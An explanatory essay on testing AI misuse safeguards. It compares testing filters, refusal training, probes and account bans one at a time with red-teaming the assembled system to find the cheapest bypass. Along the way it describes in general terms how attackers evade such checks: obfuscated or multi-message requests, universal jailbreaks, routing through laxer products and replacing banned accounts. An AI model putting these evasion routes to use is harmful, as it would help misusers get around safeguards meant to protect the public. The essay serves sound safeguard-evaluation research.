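# Does testing AI safeguards one component at a time find the cheapest way past the whole system?

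## How AI safeguards are layered and how they are tested

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large language models that can write software, explain research and answer technical questions. A model that helps a biologist may also help someone build a biological weapon, and a model that finds flaws in software can help someone break into it. Developers use misuse safeguards to withhold this kind of help. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a set of recommendations from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines these safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from an AI system.

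The first safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's Gemini models, this training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The paper also reports that developers of the most capable models now routinely run separate programs to check the model's inputs and outputs. According to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), every current technique for managing AI risk is flawed, but layering them can give much stronger protection. Each of these safeguards is a component, and the assembled system is the model as users encounter it, with all its safeguards working together.

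### The path of a request

One person might ask an AI model for instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, while another, a nursing student, might ask the same model how the vaccine against that pathogen works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with most of the safeguards these two users would encounter. Real companies' documents describe the rest.

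The identity check comes first, before either of them has typed a question. It uses facts about the person, such as a verified name or a payment card, and has no access to the conversation. It can deny someone an account, and in Clymer and colleagues' design it also makes it hard for a banned user to get a second one. It can also determine which of the model's capabilities a person may use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and vetted purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards; the form for general use has extra blocks in biology and cybersecurity. In this example, both people get an ordinary account.

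Next, an input filter examines the text of the request before the model answers it. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, and it can reject a message and log the incident. It might block the student's message because she names a dangerous pathogen. That would be a false refusal, and the fear of false refusals keeps developers from setting every filter to its strictest level. An attacker's best hope is to disguise the request. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, that obfuscation or indirect phrasing often gets past filters that work on text alone. They also advise developers to let filters take in the whole conversation, since a user can spread a harmful purpose over several messages.

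If both messages get through, the model processes them and its refusal training takes effect. This component is a tendency that training has left in the model, not a separate program, and it acts on everything in the conversation so far. The model can decline or answer only the harmless part. The student gets her explanation, and the attacker also gets the beginning of a reply if the disguise works.

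While the model writes, probes can monitor its activations, the numbers the network computes internally at each step. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect patterns in those numbers that are associated with harmful content. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* presents probes as a promising alternative to text monitors, which can add considerable delay and computation. Timm and colleagues think probes can also be harder to fool, because they depend on how the model itself processes what it is producing. A probe's alarm can lead to a further check instead of ending the conversation. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, a probe in Claude Opus 5 screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier.

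An output filter then checks the reply. In the hypothetical system, it gets the request and the reply together, which makes some disguises easier to catch, and it blocks and logs anything it classifies as harmful. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers document, notes that Anthropic's classifiers can cut off a reply while it is still streaming. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a gentler option, which is to add instructions behind the scenes when a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, so that the model answers differently. If the output filter also misses the attack, the attacker gets the answer he wanted to this one question.

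Account bans work over a longer period and are based on an account's record of suspicious requests. Clymer and colleagues have their developer suspend the account first, then warn the user, then ban the account; in the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Companies also ban accounts in practice. One Anthropic study draws on 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The student, who has perhaps one mistaken flag on her account, should not notice any of these measures.

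Patching comes last. The developer collects bypasses that its classifiers caught, that people posted online or that outsiders submitted for a reward (a bug bounty), and retrains the model and the filters on them. In the hypothetical system this happens every 24 hours, so a bypass may stop working within two days. Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 has sections on offline monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response, and the company's risk report of February 2026 also lists these measures. The May 2025 report says that the overall effectiveness of the safeguards may shift as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

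The same model can be protected by different components depending on where a user reaches it. *Beyond Training* records that Google's cloud service adds its own filter for images of child abuse to the Anthropic models it hosts. OpenAI offers businesses a toolkit for building input and output checks into their own products, but each business writes its own rules, and OpenAI recommends but does not require that they verify customers' identities. An attacker who meets a strict check in one product may therefore find a laxer one in another built on the same model.

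### What testers measure

A bypass is any way to get help that the safeguards are meant to withhold. The attacker in the example found a bypass for one question. Testers want to know how often a bypass works and what an attacker needs to carry it out.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. An attack that works on 10 requests out of 40 has a rate of 25 percent.

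A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cybersecurity. Building a weapon raises many questions, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to find a new method for each one. Timm and colleagues set the threshold for "most" at 75 percent of the 72 requests they had for each domain, or 54 requests. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the method must turn any question into one that gets the same response as unrestricted access to the model would.

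Evasion cost is the time, money, computation or accounts that an attacker spends to get past the safeguards. Someone who spends 30 hours looking for a bypass and another 10 replacing banned accounts has an evasion cost of 40 hours. Timm and colleagues measure it in dollars. With their tools, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about \$58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a statistical lower bound on the cost of the same kind of search. Clymer and colleagues prefer a curve relating the hours an attacker has spent to the number of harmful requests fulfilled, such as two requests after 10 hours and twenty after 50. The choice of unit matters a lot for comparing attacks.

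Ranking attacks by success rate can give a different order from ranking them by effort. A crude attack that succeeds 5 percent of the time and takes a minute to try may be a better choice than one that succeeds 90 percent of the time but took an expert three months to develop, provided that the 5 percent includes the answer the attacker needs.

The cheapest bypass is the successful method that takes a given kind of attacker the least effort. Suppose three methods get through a system, taking 300, 40 and 12 hours. The safeguards delay anyone who can find the third method by only 12 hours. Testers who found only the first two would report 40 hours, even if all their measurements were correct.

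### Testing a part and testing the whole

A component test evaluates one safeguard, or a few, with the others absent or held fixed. On the system above, a tester could run a thousand labelled messages through the input filter, with no model behind it, and count how many disguised harmful messages it lets through and how many innocent ones it blocks. The tester could also switch the filters off and measure how often the model's refusal training fails. Either test gives a fairly clean measure of one safeguard, so a developer who gets a bad result knows which part to repair. Anthropic tested a single layer, its biological-weapons classifiers, in bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026.

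In an end-to-end test, the tester has to get harmful help from the complete system. They sign up as a customer would, pass the identity check, and then try to get the help while the filters, probes and account bans are all running.

The two tests give different kinds of results. The first might show that the input filter misses 4 percent of disguised requests, while the second might show that a tester got a complete answer after spending 60 hours and losing three accounts. Nobody can work out the second result from the first without further assumptions, such as whether the output filter misses the same requests as the input filter.

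Many tests fall between the two. Timm and colleagues sent their attacks to the models through the providers' public programming interfaces, which software developers use. Such a test covers much of the assembled system at once because it includes whatever filters and monitors the provider runs there, even if the testers don't know what those are. But the 1,500 attacks were static, meaning that the team fixed them in advance, including the follow-up messages. The team left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target, because they are expensive, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the most robust systems.

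Account bans are hard to include in a test because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, a red team (people engaged to look for bypasses) that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks and produces more volatile results. Their hypothetical developer therefore runs the main test with every safeguard except bans. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells her and adds a penalty to her time. The developer sets the penalty using a second test, in which a separate team tries to get around the identity check. If the second test suggests that replacing an account takes 6 hours, a tester who spent 30 hours and would have lost four accounts gets a score of 54 hours.

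Such a test is nearly end-to-end. The tester faces the model and the filters together, and she has a reason to keep a low profile because bans still count against her. But she never has to continue from a new account under a new name, and 24 of her 54 hours come from somebody else's experiment. Part of the penalty may rest on expert judgement instead, which Clymer and colleagues use to account for illegal ways of getting accounts that are open to real attackers but not to testers. Even with live bans, a law-abiding team could not test those methods.

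### What the AI Security Institute recommends

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the AI Security Institute published in February 2025 when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, is the closest thing Britain has to official guidance on AI safeguards and how to test them. It sorts safeguards into three classes. System safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and probes, stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep dangerous people out of the system altogether. Maintenance safeguards, such as patching, keep the others effective over time.

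The institute then asks developers to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers in question and any assumptions.
2. List the safeguards that the deployed system will have.
3. Gather and document evidence that they are sufficient, with outside parties either collecting some of it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks will appear.
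5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim made in the first step.

Developers can use several types of evidence in the third step, including automated attacks and tests on existing sets of requests. For red-team exercises, the AI Security Institute allows tests of "either all safeguards combined or individual components", and its summary of the guidance does not rank one above the other. A developer could therefore follow all five steps using only evidence about individual components and a written argument that connects them.

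Whether such an argument is reliable depends on whether component tests reveal the lowest cost, for a given kind of attacker, of getting harmful help from the deployed system. The answer may differ between, say, an intelligence service and the novice whom Clymer and colleagues have in mind, who has little relevant experience and less than \$30,000. One view is that component tests estimate this cost closely enough to base decisions on, if capable testers attack each part and the developer combines the results under cautious assumptions. The other is that only an attack on the assembled system can find the cheapest bypass, because safeguards affect one another and attackers choose their own route.

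## The case for testing components separately and combining the results

A tester who gets a harmful answer after 60 hours and three lost accounts has shown the developer how much effort a bypass took, but perhaps not which safeguard to repair. The developer will also want to retrain its filters long before anyone has time to repeat the test. Practical engineering problems like these make up much of the case for component tests, and developers would want such tests even if they had no interest in the cheapest bypass. Estimating the cheapest bypass from component tests also requires combining the results, and Clymer and colleagues have worked out how a developer could do that.

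### What separate tests are good for

An overall result can hide a safeguard that does nothing. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, placed filters in front of AI models and counted how many refusals came from the filter and how many from the model. In one comparison, they sent 100 harmful requests to the same model behind two different filters. With a filter that reads only text, the system refused 91 requests, but all 91 refusals came from the model's own training. The filter blocked none of the requests because it could not read the form in which they arrived. With a filter that also reads images, the system refused all 100 requests, and the filter blocked 99 of them.

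A developer who moved the text-only filter to a model that refuses less often would unexpectedly find that it gave little or no protection. Zhang and colleagues tested one such model, which gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests without a filter. The rate was 59 and 61 percent with two text-only filters, but fell to 2 percent with the filter that also reads images. The developer could have predicted these results by testing the filters alone.

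Testers can get some of this information without a separate test. Each filter replaces a blocked answer with a fixed sentence, so Zhang and colleagues counted blocks by counting that sentence in the combined system's stored replies. But such records show only which safeguard acted first, not what the next one would have done. In another of their settings, the filter blocked 98 of 100 requests, and those 98 never reached the model. To learn how the model would have handled them, testers have to switch the filter off and send them again.

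It matters which part failed because different faults need different repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), an account of joint testing with American and British government institutes, mentions more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how the company enforces its policies, and some to extra training for its classifiers. To let the testers probe individual parts, OpenAI switched off selected safeguards. (The company also calls the end-to-end part of the work especially beneficial, so it is hardly a witness for component tests alone.)

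Other developers also test safeguards both individually and as integrated systems, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The report says that individual tests locate weaknesses earlier and more precisely, and allow targeted improvements. For instance, a developer can test a filter before finishing the model it will protect. The report also says that combined tests reveal weaknesses among parts that each work correctly alone.

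Component tests also take little effort to repeat. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its model and filters every 24 hours, and no red team can repeat its full work every day. But the developer can run a stored set of labelled messages through the new filter overnight to check that it still catches what the previous version caught and has not started blocking nursing students. The stored set does become outdated, because it contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

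Human testers can work in a similar cycle. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers evaluated successive versions of the company's classifiers. The testers had access to the classifiers' scores, so they could tell even from a failed attempt whether they were getting closer. They also received versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, and could develop an attack against a weak version before refining it against a stronger one. Testing components this way helps people find attacks on the whole system, a use that even a sceptic about adding up separate results could accept.

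Some results carry over from one model to the next. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about AI systems that control robots, plugs each filter into the same robot agent, so any difference in the results comes from the filter. The paper reports both how often a filter fails to intervene and how often the harm then happens. The harm rate is typically lower than the miss rate, because the robot doesn't always manage to carry out the harmful instruction. In that setting, the miss rate errs on the side of caution by overstating the danger. The developer can reuse the miss rate for a more competent robot, but not the harm rate, because such a robot could carry out more of the harmful instructions that the filter misses.

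Finally, some safeguards get in the way of testing the others. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its work with Clymer and colleagues, explains that evaluating all safeguards at once is often impractical, so their paper shows how to test components separately and combine the results. OpenAI, for example, turned off account bans for the institute's testers and then argued for the bans' likely effect. Towards the end of the work, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker and led to a ban. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how much a ban would have hindered the attacker, which would be very little if he could open another account in ten minutes.

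To combine results, a developer needs a result for every part. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations concentrate on the safeguards around the model and do not cover the whole set, which includes access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results from all the parts into composite "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A developer who follows the AI Security Institute's principles by testing only individual parts, and skips the identity checks, has no result for those checks to include.

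### A safety case with one part removed

Clymer and colleagues present their method as a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer wants to show that its AI assistant does not raise the expected amount of some large-scale harm above a set threshold.

The test starts with harmful requests that experts write to cover each stage of a path to a particular harm. The people who build the safeguards should not see these requests, because they might tune the safeguards to them. A red team then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may reword a request, break it up, take the requests in any order and assemble an answer from several conversations. They may use whatever a novice attacker could use, including a cash budget and bypasses sold on black markets. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means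 as helpful as the same model without safeguards.

Refusal training, input filters and output filters all run during this main evaluation, as does a slightly altered form of patching. A separate ban evaluation covers only account bans and the identity checks that make them effective. It sets the time penalty that testers in the main evaluation receive in place of each ban. The method therefore tests most of the system together and uses arithmetic only to add the effect of bans, which are awkward to include directly. The paper doesn't support testing refusal training and filters in separate experiments and multiplying their failure rates.

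The developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks. If the next model has the same checks, the developer can reuse the price of a ban. It may even be able to take that price from an existing study.

### If the price of a ban is wrong

Which strategy is cheapest can depend heavily on that price. Suppose a red team can choose between strategy A, which takes 40 hours and never triggers a ban, and strategy B, which takes 6 hours but loses 20 accounts.

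| Cost of replacing an account | Strategy A | Strategy B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 hours | 26 hours | B |
| 2 hours | 40 hours | 46 hours | A |

The two strategies take the same time when an account takes 1.7 hours to replace. Suppose the developer sets this penalty at 2 hours when the true figure is 1. The testers choose A and report 40 hours, but a real attacker can use B and get through in 26. If the developer instead sets the penalty at 1 hour when the true figure is 2, the testers report B at 26 hours, although an attacker could do no better than A at 40. Underestimating the safeguards in this way is the safer mistake, but the developer may still spend its time fixing the less important weakness.

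Raising the price assigned to a ban never makes any strategy cheaper. A developer that deliberately sets this price too low therefore can't overestimate the cost of the cheapest strategy, provided that the testers find the strategies that attackers would find. This is an advantage of the method, because the developer doesn't need to know the exact price of an account, only a figure that it is confident is too low. The drawback is that the developer is less certain which weakness to fix first.

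The time penalty also solves part of the problem, because it gives testers a reason to look for a quiet method like A. If the developer instead switched bans off and added the time lost to them at the end, testers would have no reason to look beyond B, which takes 6 hours. At 2 hours per account, B's total would be 46 hours, even though A takes only 40.

However, the penalty can't correct a wrong price. If the developer later learns the true price, it can recalculate the totals for the strategies in its records, but not for a strategy that no tester developed because bans made it look too expensive.

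A flat price per ban may also be too simple. In the hypothetical system, trying to replace a banned account is likely to arouse suspicion, so the twentieth account may well be harder to get than the first. Multiplying the price of one replacement by twenty would then understate the cost of B. If an attacker can buy accounts in bulk, the same calculation would overstate it. A team that measures only the first replacement would miss both effects.

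### Patching and the curves

A test of the whole system can also understate the effect of patching. A real attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use only a few answers a day because the rest of the project takes time, and the developer may have patched the jailbreak by the time he comes back for more. A tester doesn't have to carry out the project, so she can use the same jailbreak for all her requests in an afternoon, before the developer has time to patch it.

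Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch the system every 24 hours during the main evaluation, or after a certain number of fulfilled requests if that comes sooner. They set the number at three in their example safety case because the experts in it judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day.

If testers rarely find a jailbreak, there will be few patches to judge, so an appendix to the paper offers a separate evaluation. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variants and gives each one to a different tester. A single discovery might then yield twenty observations of how patching performs. This makes the estimate steadier, though perhaps less so than twenty independent jailbreaks would, because a patch that stops every variant of one jailbreak may do nothing against a different method.

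After applying the penalties, the developer has one evasion-cost curve for each tester. It combines the curves and extrapolates them into a smooth trend. Clymer and colleagues keep a distribution of how many requests different people fulfil in a given time, rather than a single average.

Averaging testers' times can hide the fastest bypass. Suppose one tester needs 2 hours to get a set of requests past the safeguards and another needs 98. The average is 50 hours. If attackers give up after 20 hours, someone looking only at the average would expect the safeguards to stop them all, but one of the two testers would have got through.

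Even the distribution can understate the risk after release, because a user who finds a bypass quickly may post it online. The developer therefore keeps the evaluation running while the model is in use and lets testers search for bypasses that other people have shared. Clymer and colleagues favour continuous testing partly because curves are hard to extrapolate reliably between occasional evaluations.

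### From delay to harm

The evasion-cost curves show how long safeguards hold people up. The uplift model turns that delay into an estimate of harm. It compares a world with the safeguarded assistant to a world without the assistant, and it uses these quantities:

- $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, where an attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.
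- $D$ is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- $T$ is the time that a person puts into an attempt. It varies from person to person, and $f_T(t)$ is its probability density, which describes how common each length of time $t$ is.
- $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ are the probabilities that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds with no assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the safeguarded assistant.
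- $r$ is the number of harmful requests a person has had answered so far.
- $Q$ is the number of such requests a novice makes per unit of time when the assistant has no safeguards.
- $E(r)$ is the total time a person spends evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered. It also varies between people, with probability density $f_{E,r}$.

The risk in each world, $R$, is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average probability of success:

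$$R_{\text{none}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The uplift, $U$, is the harm that the safeguarded assistant adds:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

The first of these equations corrects an apparent misprint. In the formula for risk with no assistant, the paper prints $p_{\text{pre}}$ where its own definitions require $p_{\text{none}}$. As printed, the formula would calculate uplift by subtracting the risk posed by an unprotected assistant. The uplift could then never be above zero, because safeguards that only slow people down can't make the assistant more dangerous than it would be without them.

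One more equation brings in the results of the safeguard evaluation:

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Without safeguards, a person needs time $r/Q$ to make $r$ requests. With safeguards, they need an additional $E(r)$ to reach the same chance of success. Suppose someone makes 100 requests at 10 a day and spends 15 days on evasion. The requests would take 10 days without safeguards and 25 days with them, so $p_{\text{post}}(25) = p_{\text{pre}}(10)$. The person can still succeed, but if they give up before day 25, their chance of success will be lower than it would have been after 10 days without safeguards.

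A fuller calculation, again with invented numbers, combines the parts. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, half lasting 50 days and half lasting 100 days, and evasion still takes 15 days per 100 requests. A 50-day attempt then consists of 20 days of requests and 30 days of evasion, so it has the same chance of success as a 20-day attempt without safeguards, say 1 percent. A 100-day attempt has the same chance as a 40-day attempt without safeguards, say 3 percent.

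| Situation | Success in 50 days | Success in 100 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 4% | 10% | 7 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 3% | 2 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.75 successful attacks a year, and multiplying by $D$ gives the added damage. Without safeguards it would add 5.75.

Now suppose the ban evaluation overestimated the time needed to replace accounts, and evasion really takes 10 days per 100 requests. The 50-day and 100-day attempts would then make as much progress as 25-day and 50-day attempts without safeguards. If those attempts have a 1.5 and 4 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes with safeguards is 2.75 a year and the uplift is 1.5. The developer overestimated evasion time by half and therefore reported half the true uplift.

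One advantage of combining results in this way is that anyone can change a number and see how the overall result changes. The Frontier Model Forum says developers and outside researchers have begun to build such models, and suggests using sensitivity analysis to find the factors that most affect the remaining risk. If doubling the price of a ban hardly changes the result, the developer can leave the ban evaluation as it is and spend its money on the main evaluation. A single end-to-end result is much less useful for this kind of analysis.

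Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error makes the system look more dangerous than it is. One assumption is that novices will make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unprotected assistant. A real attacker might well skip the closely guarded questions and find those answers elsewhere. The main evaluation allows for some of this, because testers may start with the easiest requests.

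Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If an assistant helps a novice do something he could never have done alone, it is less obvious how to express that help as days saved.

### What has to be conservative

The safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones. Four of them carry the assumption that the estimates err on the safe side:

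- Claim C2.2.1 is that the main evaluation doesn't overstate the strength of the safeguards.
- Claim C2.2.1.3 is that the safeguards in that evaluation, apart from those with their own test, are a conservative stand-in for the ones in use.
- Claim C2.2.2 is that the separate evaluations, such as the one for bans, are conservative.
- Claim C2.2.3 is that the uplift model, given those results, doesn't understate the current risk.

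For the main evaluation, the developer can cite hard facts, such as the testers' credentials, their pay for successful bypasses and their access to information about the safeguards. The evidence for the uplift model is expert assessment. The evidence on bans falls in between, since a skilled team has tested the identity checks but experts have to adjust for the illegal methods the team couldn't try.

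The argument also requires that the developer can simply add the estimates together, which is not among the four claims. Each estimate could be cautious on its own and the total could still be too high. For example, the easiest way to replace a banned account might be to sign up through another company's product that has weaker filters. An attacker who bought an account there would also need less time to bypass the filters. The ban team would record the price of the account, but the main red team would record the hours needed against the stronger filters, so the sum would be too high. A developer could reduce this danger by testing bans and filters together for a few attackers, even if it lacks the resources to do so for the whole red team.

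Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they advise caution if a safety case is sensitive to its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, which seems fair if the alternative is for experts to make the same guesses in their heads.

Later work on modelling misuse has the same problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives results from nine risk models and recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attacks by their chance of success and the harm from each success, then scale the result according to who can use the model and how. Their evidence is strongest for the total damage from cybercrime and weakest for how much the conditions of access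 reduce it. That reduction is the most important estimate here, and safeguard evaluations would have to provide it.

A developer can respond to uncertainty by choosing a cautious value for every estimate, but these safety margins multiply. If it doubles its estimates of both the number of attempts and the damage per success, the estimated uplift is four times as high before it tests any safeguard. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations will raise false alarms and burden AI companies for no good reason. They leave it to future work to develop reliable evaluations that need less caution.

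They also concede that the argument suits some threats better than others. If there are many ways to cause a kind of harm, as with cyberattacks, experts will struggle to write a set of requests that covers them all. A developer could instead test a few tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent uses. If testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. The developer would still have to justify the choice of tasks with evidence or expert judgement.

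Responding in time is a harder problem. The hypothetical developer gives itself a month to respond to signs of rising risk. In one simulation with example parameters, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, and the risk passes the threshold three months later. A month is enough here because novices need a long time to turn the answers into harm. If they needed only a few days, the developer would respond too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question.

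The safety case is also hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. Safeguards in this model protect people by slowing attackers down, and they add little delay when an attacker needs only a few answers. At the rate in the worked example, getting five answers would add less than a day.

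## The case for attacking the assembled system

Clymer and colleagues add the hours an attacker spends getting past the filter to the hours spent dealing with bans. That total is right only if the attacker has to spend both in full. People who favour end-to-end tests doubt that anyone can establish this from the separate figures, however accurate they are.

Their argument has three premises:

1. An attacker chooses the route to the harmful help.
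2. A component test fixes at least part of the route in advance.
3. The cheapest route may be one that no component test included.

If all three are true, a developer could measure every component correctly and still miss the cheapest bypass.

The idea that attackers choose their route is old in computer security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, cites a textbook's "Principle of Easiest Penetration", which tells defenders to assume that an intruder will take whatever way in he can find. Herley is wary of treating this as a prediction. Many possible attacks never happen, and he mentions using a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble. A novice who wants help from an AI model may also stick with the first method he reads about, even if an easier one exists. It is safer to treat the principle as a cautious assumption about what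 a given kind of attacker might do.

Tests differ in how much of the attacker's route they fix in advance. Sending a thousand labelled messages to an input filter fixes nearly everything, including the wording. A red team that writes its own messages to attack the same filter can choose the wording but still can't attack any other part of the system. Clymer and colleagues' main evaluation fixes far less, so the argument is much weaker against their method than against a set of isolated tests.

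### Two bounds on the cheapest bypass

Let $c_i$ be the least it costs a given kind of attacker to defeat component $i$ alone. Let $C^*$ be the cost of the cheapest bypass, which is the least it costs the same attacker to get harmful help from the assembled system. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed a very similar measure for ordinary software. His "cost to break" is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system.

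Under certain conditions, $C^*$ is at least as large as the largest component cost:

$$C^* \ge \max_i c_i$$

This holds if every successful attack has to defeat every component, and if each component works in the system as it did in its test. The cheapest attack on the whole system, which costs $C^*$, must then defeat each component $i$. Defeating component $i$ costs at least $c_i$, so $C^*$ is at least as large as every $c_i$, including the largest.

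The condition about the test is easy to break by accident. Suppose a developer tests its input filter at a strict setting, then loosens the filter because it blocks too many questions from nursing students. Attackers now face an easier filter than the testers did, so the test overstates the effort needed to get past it.

A different condition gives an upper bound:

$$C^* \le \sum_i c_i$$

If an attacker can combine the cheapest attacks on each component and they all still work, the combination gets past the whole system for the sum of their costs. The cheapest attack on the system therefore can't cost more than that sum. But attacks can interfere with one another. A disguise that hides a request's purpose from a filter might also hide it from the model, which then answers a different question from the one the attacker meant to ask.

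If the conditions for both bounds hold, the component tests give a useful estimate of $C^*$. The sum of $n$ costs is at most $n$ times the largest, so a developer with three components would know $C^*$ to within a factor of three.

If neither set of conditions holds, $C^*$ could be below the largest component cost or above the sum, and the developer can't tell from the component costs alone which error they are making. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about success rates, finding that separately measured breaches don't predict the assembled system "in either direction".

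### Three components

Suppose a system has an input filter that takes 10 hours to defeat, refusal training that takes 20 hours, and an output filter that takes 40 hours. The numbers are invented, but for now we will treat them as the true times.

| How the attacks combine | Cheapest bypass |
|---|---|
| Each component needs separate work | 70 hours |
| One method defeats all three | 40 hours |
| The separate attacks interfere | More than 70 hours |
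| A route misses the output filter | 20 to 30 hours |

If each component takes separate work, nothing the attacker learns about one helps with the next, and he has to spend the full time on each. If his method is reusable, the attack that took 40 hours to develop against the output filter also gets past the other two components. If the attacks interfere with each other, he has three working methods after 70 hours but finds that they don't work together. The times measured for the individual components put no upper limit on how much longer he will need.

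An attacker might avoid the output filter by going through another company's product built on the same model. He then has to defeat only the input filter and the refusal training, which takes 20 hours if one method works on both and 30 if he needs two. This assumes that getting into the other product takes no time. We would need evidence from deployed systems to know whether they have such routes.

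Now suppose the developer's safety case requires the system to delay a novice by at least 35 hours. The system passes unless some route bypasses the output filter. A cautious developer would report 40 hours, because it can't rule out a reusable method, and separate work or interference could only add to that time. So a developer that reports the longest time for any one component, instead of the sum, doesn't need to know exactly how the attacks combine. It does need to know whether attackers can avoid the strongest component, and whether that component takes 40 hours to defeat.

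When attackers can avoid a component, testing it alone can also misdirect the developer's spending. Suppose the developer improves the output filter so that it takes 80 hours to defeat. The fastest bypass then rises from 70 to 110 hours if the attacker has to defeat each component separately, and from 40 to 80 if one method can be reused. It doesn't change for an attacker whose route avoids the filter. In all three cases, a component test would correctly show that the new filter is twice as hard to beat.

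### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a method for mapping an attacker's routes to a goal. The analyst writes the goal at the top of a diagram and divides it into smaller goals until only single steps are left. To open a safe, for instance, a thief could pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR node, which costs as much as its cheapest branch. To eavesdrop on the combination, the thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it. Those steps meet at an AND node, which costs the sum of its branches.

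Schneier's safe also shows that testing one part can overstate how much a defense improves the whole system. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for \$20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay, the bribe costs \$80,000. But the cheapest such attack rises only to \$60,000, because the thief switches to another method, which Schneier presumes is hiring thugs. A test of bribery alone would show an improvement of \$60,000, though the cheapest such attack costs only \$40,000 more.

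His larger example is PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users tended to worry about the length of the encryption key. Schneier's tree contains many cheaper ways to read someone's mail, such as recording the passphrase as the victim types it, so he argues that doubling the key length hardly matters.

However, attack trees can also combine component results. Schneier recommends building a library of them. Once somebody has worked out the tree for PGP, an analyst can put it into the tree for a larger system and needs only the cost at its top. A developer could do the same with its filters. But the developer can't get the list of routes from the filters, and Schneier admits that there is always a chance of forgetting one. He suggests passing the tree to other people, perhaps over several months, so that they can add what is missing. An end-to-end red team does similar work but looks for routes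 in the product instead of on paper.

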